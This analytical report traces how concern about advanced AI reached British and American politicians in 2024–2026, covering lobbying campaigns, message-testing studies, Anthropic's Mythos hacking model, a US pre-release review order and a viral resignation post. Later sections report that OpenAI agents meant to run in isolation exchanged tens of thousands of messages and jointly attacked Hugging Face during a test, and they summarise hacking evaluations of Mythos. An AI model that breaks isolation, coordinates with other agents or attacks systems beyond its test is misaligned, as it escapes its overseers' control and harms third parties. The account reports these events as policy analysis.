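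A campaign can also collect many signatures without reaching the people who decide policy. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others who favour the technology, according to lgonza's count of official disclosures. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers, although it also briefed the prime minister's office. Ministers would have met technology companies anyway, and a meeting does not prove influence. But ControlAI had mostly persuaded backbenchers and peers, who can ask questions and propose amendments but cannot commit the government to anything.

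### From London to Washington

ControlAI began similar work in Congress in mid-2025. By May 2026 it had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices, using the equivalent of about one full-time employee. In Britain, nine in ten introductory meetings had included the politician. In Washington, ControlAI mostly met aides, so a briefing there is weaker evidence that a legislator has heard the argument.

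ControlAI says it has also helped people send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. The number of people who wrote is smaller, since an earlier count of 160,000 messages to American and British politicians came from about 30,000 people, or more than five messages each. Offices that log every email would still have noticed the messages, though the randomised experiments give reason to doubt that emails or an advocate's briefing will change many politicians' positions.

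According to lgonza, US Representative Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. He was therefore interested in the subject before his kill-switch bill, the Hugging Face breach and Coxon's post.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

A long document published online can also reach a senior politician without a formal briefing. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. It spread widely online. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast, and the newspaper published the conversation on 15 May as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025).

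A few days later, while Vice President J. D. Vance was in Rome for the new pope's inaugural Mass, Douthat interviewed him for *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*. Vance said that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest, but had not listened to the podcast. He volunteered this, which makes it better evidence than if Douthat had asked who had influenced him. He did not say how he came across the paper. He could have seen it on X, but an aide, a friend or news of the podcast could equally have led him to it.

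Reading it does not seem to have changed his position much. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. He also said, in a passage thezvi quotes in *AI #117*, that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that he hoped the Church would provide it. It was notable for a vice president to treat a pause as a serious question, but two months later the administration published an AI plan that emphasised faster development.

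A year later, Vance told NBC News that he had deleted X from his phone for Lent and had not put it back. He had still looked at parts of the pope's new document on AI and some summaries of it. Deleting the app had not cut him off from public argument about AI, though other people may now have had more influence over what he saw of it.

### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

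Opposition to the moratorium was partly online. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on X that she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill and would have opposed it. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis campaigned against the moratorium on podcasts and social media. They reached Republican voters and made it harder to dismiss the opposition as a Democratic cause. That fits the Twitter study of 2013 and 2014, which found that members of Congress responded most to their own party's supporters.

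But many opponents could reach senators without social media. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the moratorium in May, and seventeen Republican governors signed another in late June. Child-safety groups and musicians also objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She agreed to a five-year version with exemptions. A day later, after opponents argued that the exemptions were too weak, she withdrew her support and the compromise collapsed.

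Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. The online campaign probably helped to inform Republicans and made the measure politically riskier to support, but it's hard to say whether the campaign would have succeeded without the governors or Blackburn. The vote is also poor evidence of concern about extinction, because most of the argument was about children, artists and the powers of the states.

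### The April 2026 roundtable

By spring 2026, members of Congress were asking about extinction in public. AP reported on an April roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with company executives, academics and policy experts. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should fund safety research seriously.

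Anthropic had alarmed many members by announcing that it was limiting access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. That announcement is therefore a more likely immediate cause of the discussion than a post or a campaign.

Of the eight members whose remarks AP described, only Crane spoke directly about AI destroying humanity. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic deepfakes. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised concerns about the use of AI in the war with Iran. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had nearly the opposite concern, that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. Eric Burlison of Missouri praised the industry and asked how districts could attract AI companies.

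No one in the discussion committed to a bill. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits. The members were paying attention to AI but disagreed about what the problem was.

### Extinction or concrete harms

Campaigners disagree about how to turn this scattered concern into policy. ControlAI tells politicians plainly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues, from organisations including the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI, argue that politicians will act only under public pressure. They think campaigners should build this pressure around harms people can easily imagine.

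They give three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth becomes overwhelming, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. A parent can imagine the death of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot much more easily than a takeover by machines. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until such deaths were in the news in August 2025.

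To test their argument, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages well but does not measure what people will do. Messages about extinction could rank last and still persuade a substantial minority to write to their representative. Each theme also had only three messages, and one unpopular message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Even the most popular theme may not produce political pressure. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

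A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had sought money for message tests in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. In March 2026 it published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. The two studies differ on how well jobs work as a theme, but both found that extinction works poorly.

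Supporters of direct warnings have less experimental evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who also led the Swiss study of newspapers and politicians, ran experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This answers the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from existing problems, but it doesn't address critics' other objection, that such talk fails to make people act.

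In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the probability of existential risk was 70% after the event. People who attend an event about human extinction are not typical of the public, and the study had no control group.

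ControlAI's best evidence is that more than 100 politicians signed its statement, although the first MPs and staff to see it had said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The selection problem makes it impossible to say how many signatories the briefings persuaded.

The two sides are partly talking about different audiences. In the message tests, members of the public said what would move them to act, while ControlAI asked politicians to sign a statement after a long conversation. A message that fails in a one-line advertisement can still succeed in a meeting where someone can answer questions. Schiff and Schiff ran the only randomised test of AI messages on legislators, and found no difference between their two issue frames, neither of which was about extinction.

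Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. They see this as a reason to make the public care more, because technology companies have the advantage in private. But public indifference is also a reason to brief politicians directly, since it leaves them freer to follow whoever persuades them. The better strategy may depend on whether a few advocates can compete with the companies' lobbyists, and the count of ministers' meetings in Britain suggests this is difficult.

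Britain has a precedent for public pressure over a distant danger. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of a law on climate change. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The campaign suggests that a global, gradual danger can prompt many people to write to their MPs. It doesn't show that a similar campaign about superintelligence would work today, because most people already accepted that climate change was a problem by the time of the Big Ask.

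Campaigns about concrete harms might sometimes lead to laws that reduce the risk of extinction. A coalition concerned mainly with children, artists and states' powers defeated the moratorium on state AI laws, which left California free to pass a law on catastrophic AI risks three months later. But a ban on chatbot companions for children would do little to stop a company from building a system it can't control. ControlAI declines to support policies that don't address extinction, including moratoriums on data centres, even though local opposition to data centres has mobilised far more people than any protest about superintelligence.

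## April to August 2026: how security officials took up the risks of advanced AI

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic got the attention of senior American officials much faster than ControlAI had won over politicians, because it had built a model that could break into computers.

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old, in an operating system with a reputation for security. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public. Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others could use it to repair software before attackers had a similar model.

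The table sets the main official steps beside what the public could see at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What officials learned or did | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Anthropic warns senior US officials about Mythos | The press obtains Anthropic's unpublished announcement |
| About 31 March | Vance and the Treasury secretary question technology executives | Nothing until 10 April |
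| 7 April | Some agencies already know what Mythos can do | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts access |
| 21 May | Trump postpones an order on reviewing AI models | Trump supporters have just published a letter asking for tests |
| 2 June | Trump signs a narrower order in private | The White House publishes the text |
| 21 July | Agencies are preparing the review | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
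| 4 August | Companies agree to the review | The White House keeps the details secret |

### Who heard about Mythos first

An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that the company had briefed senior American officials on everything its Mythos model could do, including its offensive capabilities, before any outside organisation had the model (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026). The discussions included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, later confirmed the briefings, explaining that "the government has to know about this stuff" (Cyber Daily, *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model*, 2026).

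On 29 March, nine days before the announcement, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The date matters because companies like to appear responsible after the event, and their later accounts may reflect this.

Axios also quoted an unpublished Anthropic blog post about Mythos that the magazine Fortune had obtained, so an official could have learned of the model from the press in late March. It isn't clear whether the leak or the first private warning came earlier. On 10 April Fortune (2026) wrote that, according to Axios, the warnings had begun at least a month before, which would probably put them ahead of the leak. But the Axios report was then only 12 days old and described the warnings as ongoing.

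A week before the announcement, Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about the security of their models, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cited CNBC. *The Wall Street Journal* described what was probably the same call in *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, although its list of participants differs. Vance was alarmed that such models could let attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, a concern the Journal's sources attributed partly to a White House briefing.

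Mythos already existed and threatened services that any politician would have to answer for, unlike the takeover in *AI 2027*, which had hardly changed Vance's position a year earlier. The briefing explains his alarm better than public attention does, because the call came before the announcement, though the leak may have contributed.

Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned Bessent about the systems they use to send each other money. One of these systems, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first three months of 2026. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos.

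According to Politico (2026), Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, also told Bessent he was worried that the government was responding too slowly. Anthropic had given Mythos to JPMorgan and other partners, so Dimon may have been relying on his own staff's tests. If so, the Treasury was hearing about the model both directly from Anthropic and through one of its customers.

### What the agencies could do

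The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was using Anthropic's model Mythos by 19 April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the time, the Pentagon, its parent department, was arguing in court that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk". That dispute began when Anthropic refused to remove its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The NSA seems to have cared more about the model's usefulness than about the quarrel between the company and the political appointees who run the department.

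CISA had also received a briefing, but it did not have access to the model. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that private companies were testing the model but the agency was not. CISA got full access only in June, and even then the White House had not told it clearly how to use the model, an official told Defense One (2026). Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported on 10 June that technology leaders in other agencies had the same complaint.

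CISA's delay shows that good private information is not always enough to make a security body act. Its officials knew about Mythos before most of the public did, but then waited about two months for the tool and the instructions they needed.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director and a political appointee, led the White House response. Four current officials and five people in industry told Politico that they feared he lacked the necessary expertise or urgency. The complaints were anonymous and came during a fight over who would control policy, so they may be unfair. The White House did act quickly on one thing, asking Anthropic not to give Mythos to more organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic announced an expansion to about 150 new organisations, after what its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) called several weeks of close collaboration with partners and the government.

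Officials treated Anthropic's claims with caution, and they had reason to, since a frightening briefing about a model also promotes it. On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A Trump adviser told Axios that Wiles's job was to hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t" (*Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

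### Britain's own tests

Britain could check Anthropic's claims itself. Its AI Security Institute, set up at the time of the Bletchley summit, received early access to Mythos, according to a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had been running hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems on the same tasks.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes a set of tests in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025.

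Real attacks involve many such steps in a row, so the institute also built a simulated company network. A complete takeover takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack a power plant.

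The institute cautioned that its test networks had no staff defending them and that Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Axios had called Mythos "a hacker's dream weapon" two weeks before anyone outside Anthropic's circle could judge whether that was right.

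In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company network could easily be luck. Finishing the industrial simulation at all is a clearer sign of progress, because no model had done it before.

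None of this required a viral post. But the institute depended on Anthropic for access, and a company that disliked its findings could presumably withhold the next model. The evaluation's practical advice was also modest. Organisations should install security updates, control who can log in and keep good records, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already recommended.

The tests also did not settle how alarmed officials should have been. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch, as Epoch AI noted in a review of the public evidence. But OpenAI had also restricted access to its strongest hacking tools, so the lack of a catastrophe may be partly due to those precautions.

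### The order that Trump postponed

By early May the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing new models. *Trump administration seeks safety review for new AI models* (Gökmen, 2026) cites an Axios report that officials had started work on a review before Anthropic released Mythos. The 7 April announcement therefore can't have prompted that work. Anthropic's earlier private warnings could have, but officials may also have had the idea before they heard of Mythos.

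Most of the known pressure for the order came from inside the government and from companies. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had a large part in drafting the order and thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they supported voluntary reviews. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests. Their rivalry makes their statements harder to interpret, because an agency that wants a new responsibility has a reason to emphasise the danger.

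Trump's supporters also pressed him publicly. In the week of 18 May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed an open letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before companies release them. Given the Twitter research on Congress, one would expect pressure from the president's own supporters to work.

On 21 May Trump postponed the order, when some of the executives he had invited to the signing were already travelling to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March, had telephoned him to object. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop AI, had also called Trump to object. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

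The next day, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government safety tests before AI systems are released. The institute campaigns for regulation, and its poll came too late to affect the postponement.

Trump signed a different version twelve days later. In the draft, companies could submit models up to 90 days before release. The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the government up to 30 days before a company shares a model with other trusted partners. It also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. This clause seems to address Sacks's fear that voluntary reviews would become licensing in practice, although the earlier draft may have contained something similar. Bannon's group got voluntary testing, but the order gives the government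 no power to block a release.

The private calls therefore seem to have had more effect on the text than the letter did. The letter may have helped persuade Trump to sign something, but his own officials may also have helped. During the delay, one of them told TechCentral.ie that the order was not cancelled and the president might still accept it with a few changes. Another said that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, thought Sacks's approach did not go far enough, while Cairncross was trying both to satisfy industry and to protect the government.

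The order's stated reason was that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" that agencies need to handle together. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to design the voluntary review, and the NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The Treasury would also lead a new centre for finding and repairing software flaws. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questioned this choice, because most of the government's technical expertise on hacking is in other departments. The order gave those departments only a consulting role in the centre. Bessent may have won the job because he had taken an early interest, prompted by the banks coming to him.

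The government was willing to go further than the voluntary order when officials thought a danger was specific. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, citing national security, and Anthropic disabled them for every customer, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These controls apparently followed Amazon's private warning.

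### The August review

On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to settle the pre-release review of AI models. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration would not publish the framework, the threshold for including a model or the list of trusted partners. The review applies only to closed models, which the public cannot download, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), which cited Axios.

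The June order gave officials 60 days, which ran out on 1 August, and that deadline is enough to explain the meeting's timing. The meeting also came two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach may have made the companies more willing to agree or led officials to add a test, but nobody outside the process can check this without the text.

There is also no good public record of who pressed for particular terms. Secrecy can be sensible when a document reveals how the NSA measures hacking ability, but it also left elected politicians poorly informed. In September Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was still asking for a classified briefing on the testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

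### Whether specialists are cut off from social media

The senior officials whom Anthropic briefed did not need social media to learn about Mythos. NSA analysts, who were further from those meetings, were "casually chatting" about the model's release in April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Defense One (2026). They were evidently discussing the same news as everyone else, and could have heard it from X, a newspaper or a colleague.

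Staff at California's cybersecurity centre also seem to have relied on public information. On 28 April, three weeks after the announcement, the centre circulated a bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), which dated the model's release to 14 April, a week too late. If the centre had taken part in Anthropic's briefings, it would probably have had the right date.

These two pieces of evidence are small, and neither shows that a post changed anyone's decision. It would be much stronger evidence if a career official cited a post as the reason for an assessment, or if a former official described what colleagues read. Still, specialists do not all seem to be insulated from public discussion. Those with access to private briefings can be ahead of it, while their junior colleagues and state officials may follow it much as other people do.

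Political appointees joined the argument openly. In October 2025 Sacks, then still the White House adviser on AI, replied on X to a public warning by one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit it (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). In a television interview on 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the planned reviews to the approval of new drugs. Allies of the administration objected, and Wiles wrote on X that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy".

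Sacks, Hassett and Wiles belong with the politicians in this comparison because they advise an elected president and none of them had a security post. They also used X to announce positions. Wiles's post shows that the White House wanted to calm its allies, but she could have learned of their objections as easily from phone calls as from X.

### Hacking, biological weapons, China and loss of control

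Security officials focused mainly on the risk of hacking. The June order covers defending government networks, fixing software flaws and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The NSA's classified test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities".

The order does not mention biological weapons. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration had already told the Commerce Department's testing centre to look at such risks, but in the spring of 2026 nobody seems to have given Bessent or Vance a reason to treat them as equally urgent.

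People on both sides of the debate over the order cited competition with China. Trump gave it as his reason for postponing the order. According to Mueller, Bessent, who wanted the order, said that the government was balancing innovation against safety to keep its lead over China. An official who mentions China may therefore want more regulation or less.

Officials mostly treated AI as a tool that a dangerous person might use. One told Politico that the government wanted an early look at new models "just to be sure that they couldn't be exploited by bad actors", according to The Daily Beast. The British institute's published tests of Mythos also measured what the model could do when directed to attack, but not whether it might attack without an instruction.

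Some elected politicians asked a broader question, as Eli Crane did when he brought up the destruction of humanity at the April roundtable. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official on the panel, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security, according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*. Two people can't represent their professions, and Crane himself had served in the military, but the contrast between them matches the difference between the roundtable and the order.

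The public evidence fits several explanations for the specialists' narrower focus. Some agencies were already responsible for dealing with hacking, but none was responsible for loss of control. Officials may also have concentrated on hacking because it was the subject of Anthropic's warnings about Mythos. Or they may have judged, perhaps correctly, that it was the most serious danger that year.

The Hugging Face breach made the distinction harder to maintain, because no criminal or foreign government had directed it. A model able to carry out such an attack might well meet the NSA's threshold, so a review designed to assess hacking ability could cover some of the systems that people fear losing control of, though it would measure how well they attack. The White House kept some details of the August framework secret, including whether it also tests how reliably these systems follow instructions.

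## September 2026: a viral resignation post and the response in Congress

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, the Hugging Face breach had been public for seven weeks. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the platform between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI took about a week to realise what the agents had done. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

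Congress therefore had detailed evidence of a serious incident before Coxon posted. Some members had acted on it, but most of them, like Ted Lieu and Greg Casar, already worked on AI. If the post mattered, it should help explain why dozens of other members spoke up in the second week of September rather than in July or August.

### What Coxon wrote and who saw it

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, according to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). The working day in Washington had already ended, so 9 September was the first on which most people in Congress could respond.

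He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that senior people who speak carefully to the press admit in private that they are afraid, according to extracts in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He also said that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made it more realistic for American companies to agree on the pace of development, according to the Croatian translation of his thread in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*. He thought that preventing a global race might take measures with greater downsides, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

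Coxon published no documents and reported no new incident. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (The Free Press Journal). He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said publicly what AI researchers discuss privately, according to the *Wall Street Journal* profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (Hindustan Times). Members of Congress who already followed AI would have learned few new facts from him.

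They did learn that people still working at the companies agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied within hours that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown (The Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*). These endorsements may have mattered a lot to politicians, since ControlAI had found that British parliamentarians were more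 willing to listen when experts backed its warning.

The post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to Bloomberg. It had 169 million on 13 September and only a little over 170 million on 24 September. Nearly nine-tenths of those views therefore came in the first two days, while Congress was still on its summer break.

X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, whether or not the user reads it. Constantin relayed a claim from *Wired* that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but the true number could have been much smaller because views can include the same person more than once.

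The view count is more useful for comparing posts. By paddo's calculation, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as the 2024 thread in which Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, announced his resignation from OpenAI, which would give Leike about six million. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and later wrote on X that "we may not survive this". His departure seems not to have drawn comparable attention, although the breach was just as recent. A warning from someone leaving an AI company evidently doesn't guarantee a large audience, even in a year with serious incidents.

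Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News on 9 September, and Coxon also spoke to CBS News. A member of Congress who did not use X could have heard his argument on television within a day.

### The first ten days in Congress

Several members of Congress made proposals on 9 September. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted a new federal regulator similar to those for nuclear power and aviation. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called for urgent talks with China about safeguards and testing. These accounts come from *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* report published by Hindustan Times.

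On the same day, Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks, to be held the following week. RedState reports that his letter cited Coxon and described "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". This is the clearest case of the post leading towards a private briefing, a sequence that no experiment has tested. But Sanders was already campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, and the members who accept his invitation may be those closest to agreeing with him.

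Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who oversees a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Sam Altman that the subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face breach. On 9 September, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to Altman about the breach. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI.

Some of the activity came from companies that had been lobbying over federal rules for years, and they could use the sudden interest as easily as campaigners who wanted to slow AI down. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote in a blog post on 9 September: "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

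Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate on how fast they develop AI, and for governments to cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to doing the first unilaterally. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed with him about slowing down.

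Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, went on CNN the next day to reject emergency action. He argued that if Congress rushed into regulating AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted members of Congress to meet leading AI executives instead, and said he had raised the idea with Trump. On 14 September, Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

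Congress returned that day. Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to advanced chips, and the danger of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Coxon had raised a similar concern about attacks in his thread, warning that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything. "Warning bells are ringing louder than they ever have," said Schumer, who may have been referring to the post, the breach, Amodei's essay or all three. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently".

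Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, sent a letter dated 15 September to Johnson and Jeffries. They asked for quick action on existing AI bills and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". Johnson then cancelled the votes planned for 17 September, and the House began its election recess a day early.

### Members who were unmoved

By 11 September, Solender had counted "dozens" of members who had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats. Even 100 would be fewer than one in five of Congress's 535 voting members. The rest may have been worried but kept quiet, or may not have thought about the issue at all.

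Some members looked into the warning and were unpersuaded. The senior Democrat who told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong still thought Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. Anonymity makes the Democrat's dismissal more believable, since a Democrat had little to gain that week from dismissing the warning in public. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu, responded to the alarm by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. He had wanted safeguards since July and seems to have wanted much the same ones in September.

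Johnson and Trump also paid attention to the warnings. They talked about AI more than they would otherwise have needed to, and argued for leaving the companies mostly alone.

### Which actions the post can explain

The table separates the reason that members gave for each action from any sign that they had started work before 8 September.

| Action | Reason or subject given | Work before the post |
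|---|---|---|
| Sanders's private briefing | Coxon's warning | No sign of any |
| Luna's special session | The September warnings | No sign of any |
| Khanna's federal regulator | General danger from AI | Unclear |
| Van Hollen's talks with China | A US–China meeting later that month | Unclear |
| Hawley's investigation | The Hugging Face breach | Probably |
| Blumenthal's letter | The Hugging Face breach | Probably |
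| House select committee | Getting Congress to deal with AI | Lieu and Bill Foster met Jeffries the week before |
| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Keeping control of AI systems | Introduced on 23 July |
| Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Nuclear and biological threats | Under way by late July |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | Proposed the week before |
| Schumer's classified briefing | Testing, chips and cyberattacks | Unclear |
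| Letter from ten House members | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | The bills, but probably not the letter |

The post contributed most to an invitation and a proposal for a meeting, both of which are quick to produce. The bills, which take months, were all started before the post, as was the plan for a House select committee. Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Lieu had already discussed the committee with Jeffries, who had not decided whether to pursue it if his party won the House.

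Politicians' stated reasons for acting aren't always what prompted them. Hawley and Blumenthal both wrote to Altman about an incident that OpenAI had disclosed seven weeks earlier, and Blumenthal wrote the day after Coxon's post. Hawley's staff had probably begun before the post, perhaps after the reports of 26 August, because an investigation is hard to prepare in one day. But the post could have persuaded the senators to send their letters that week instead of the next. They also had a reason not to mention it, since a subcommittee can investigate an actual break-in but not a former employee's opinion about the end of the decade.

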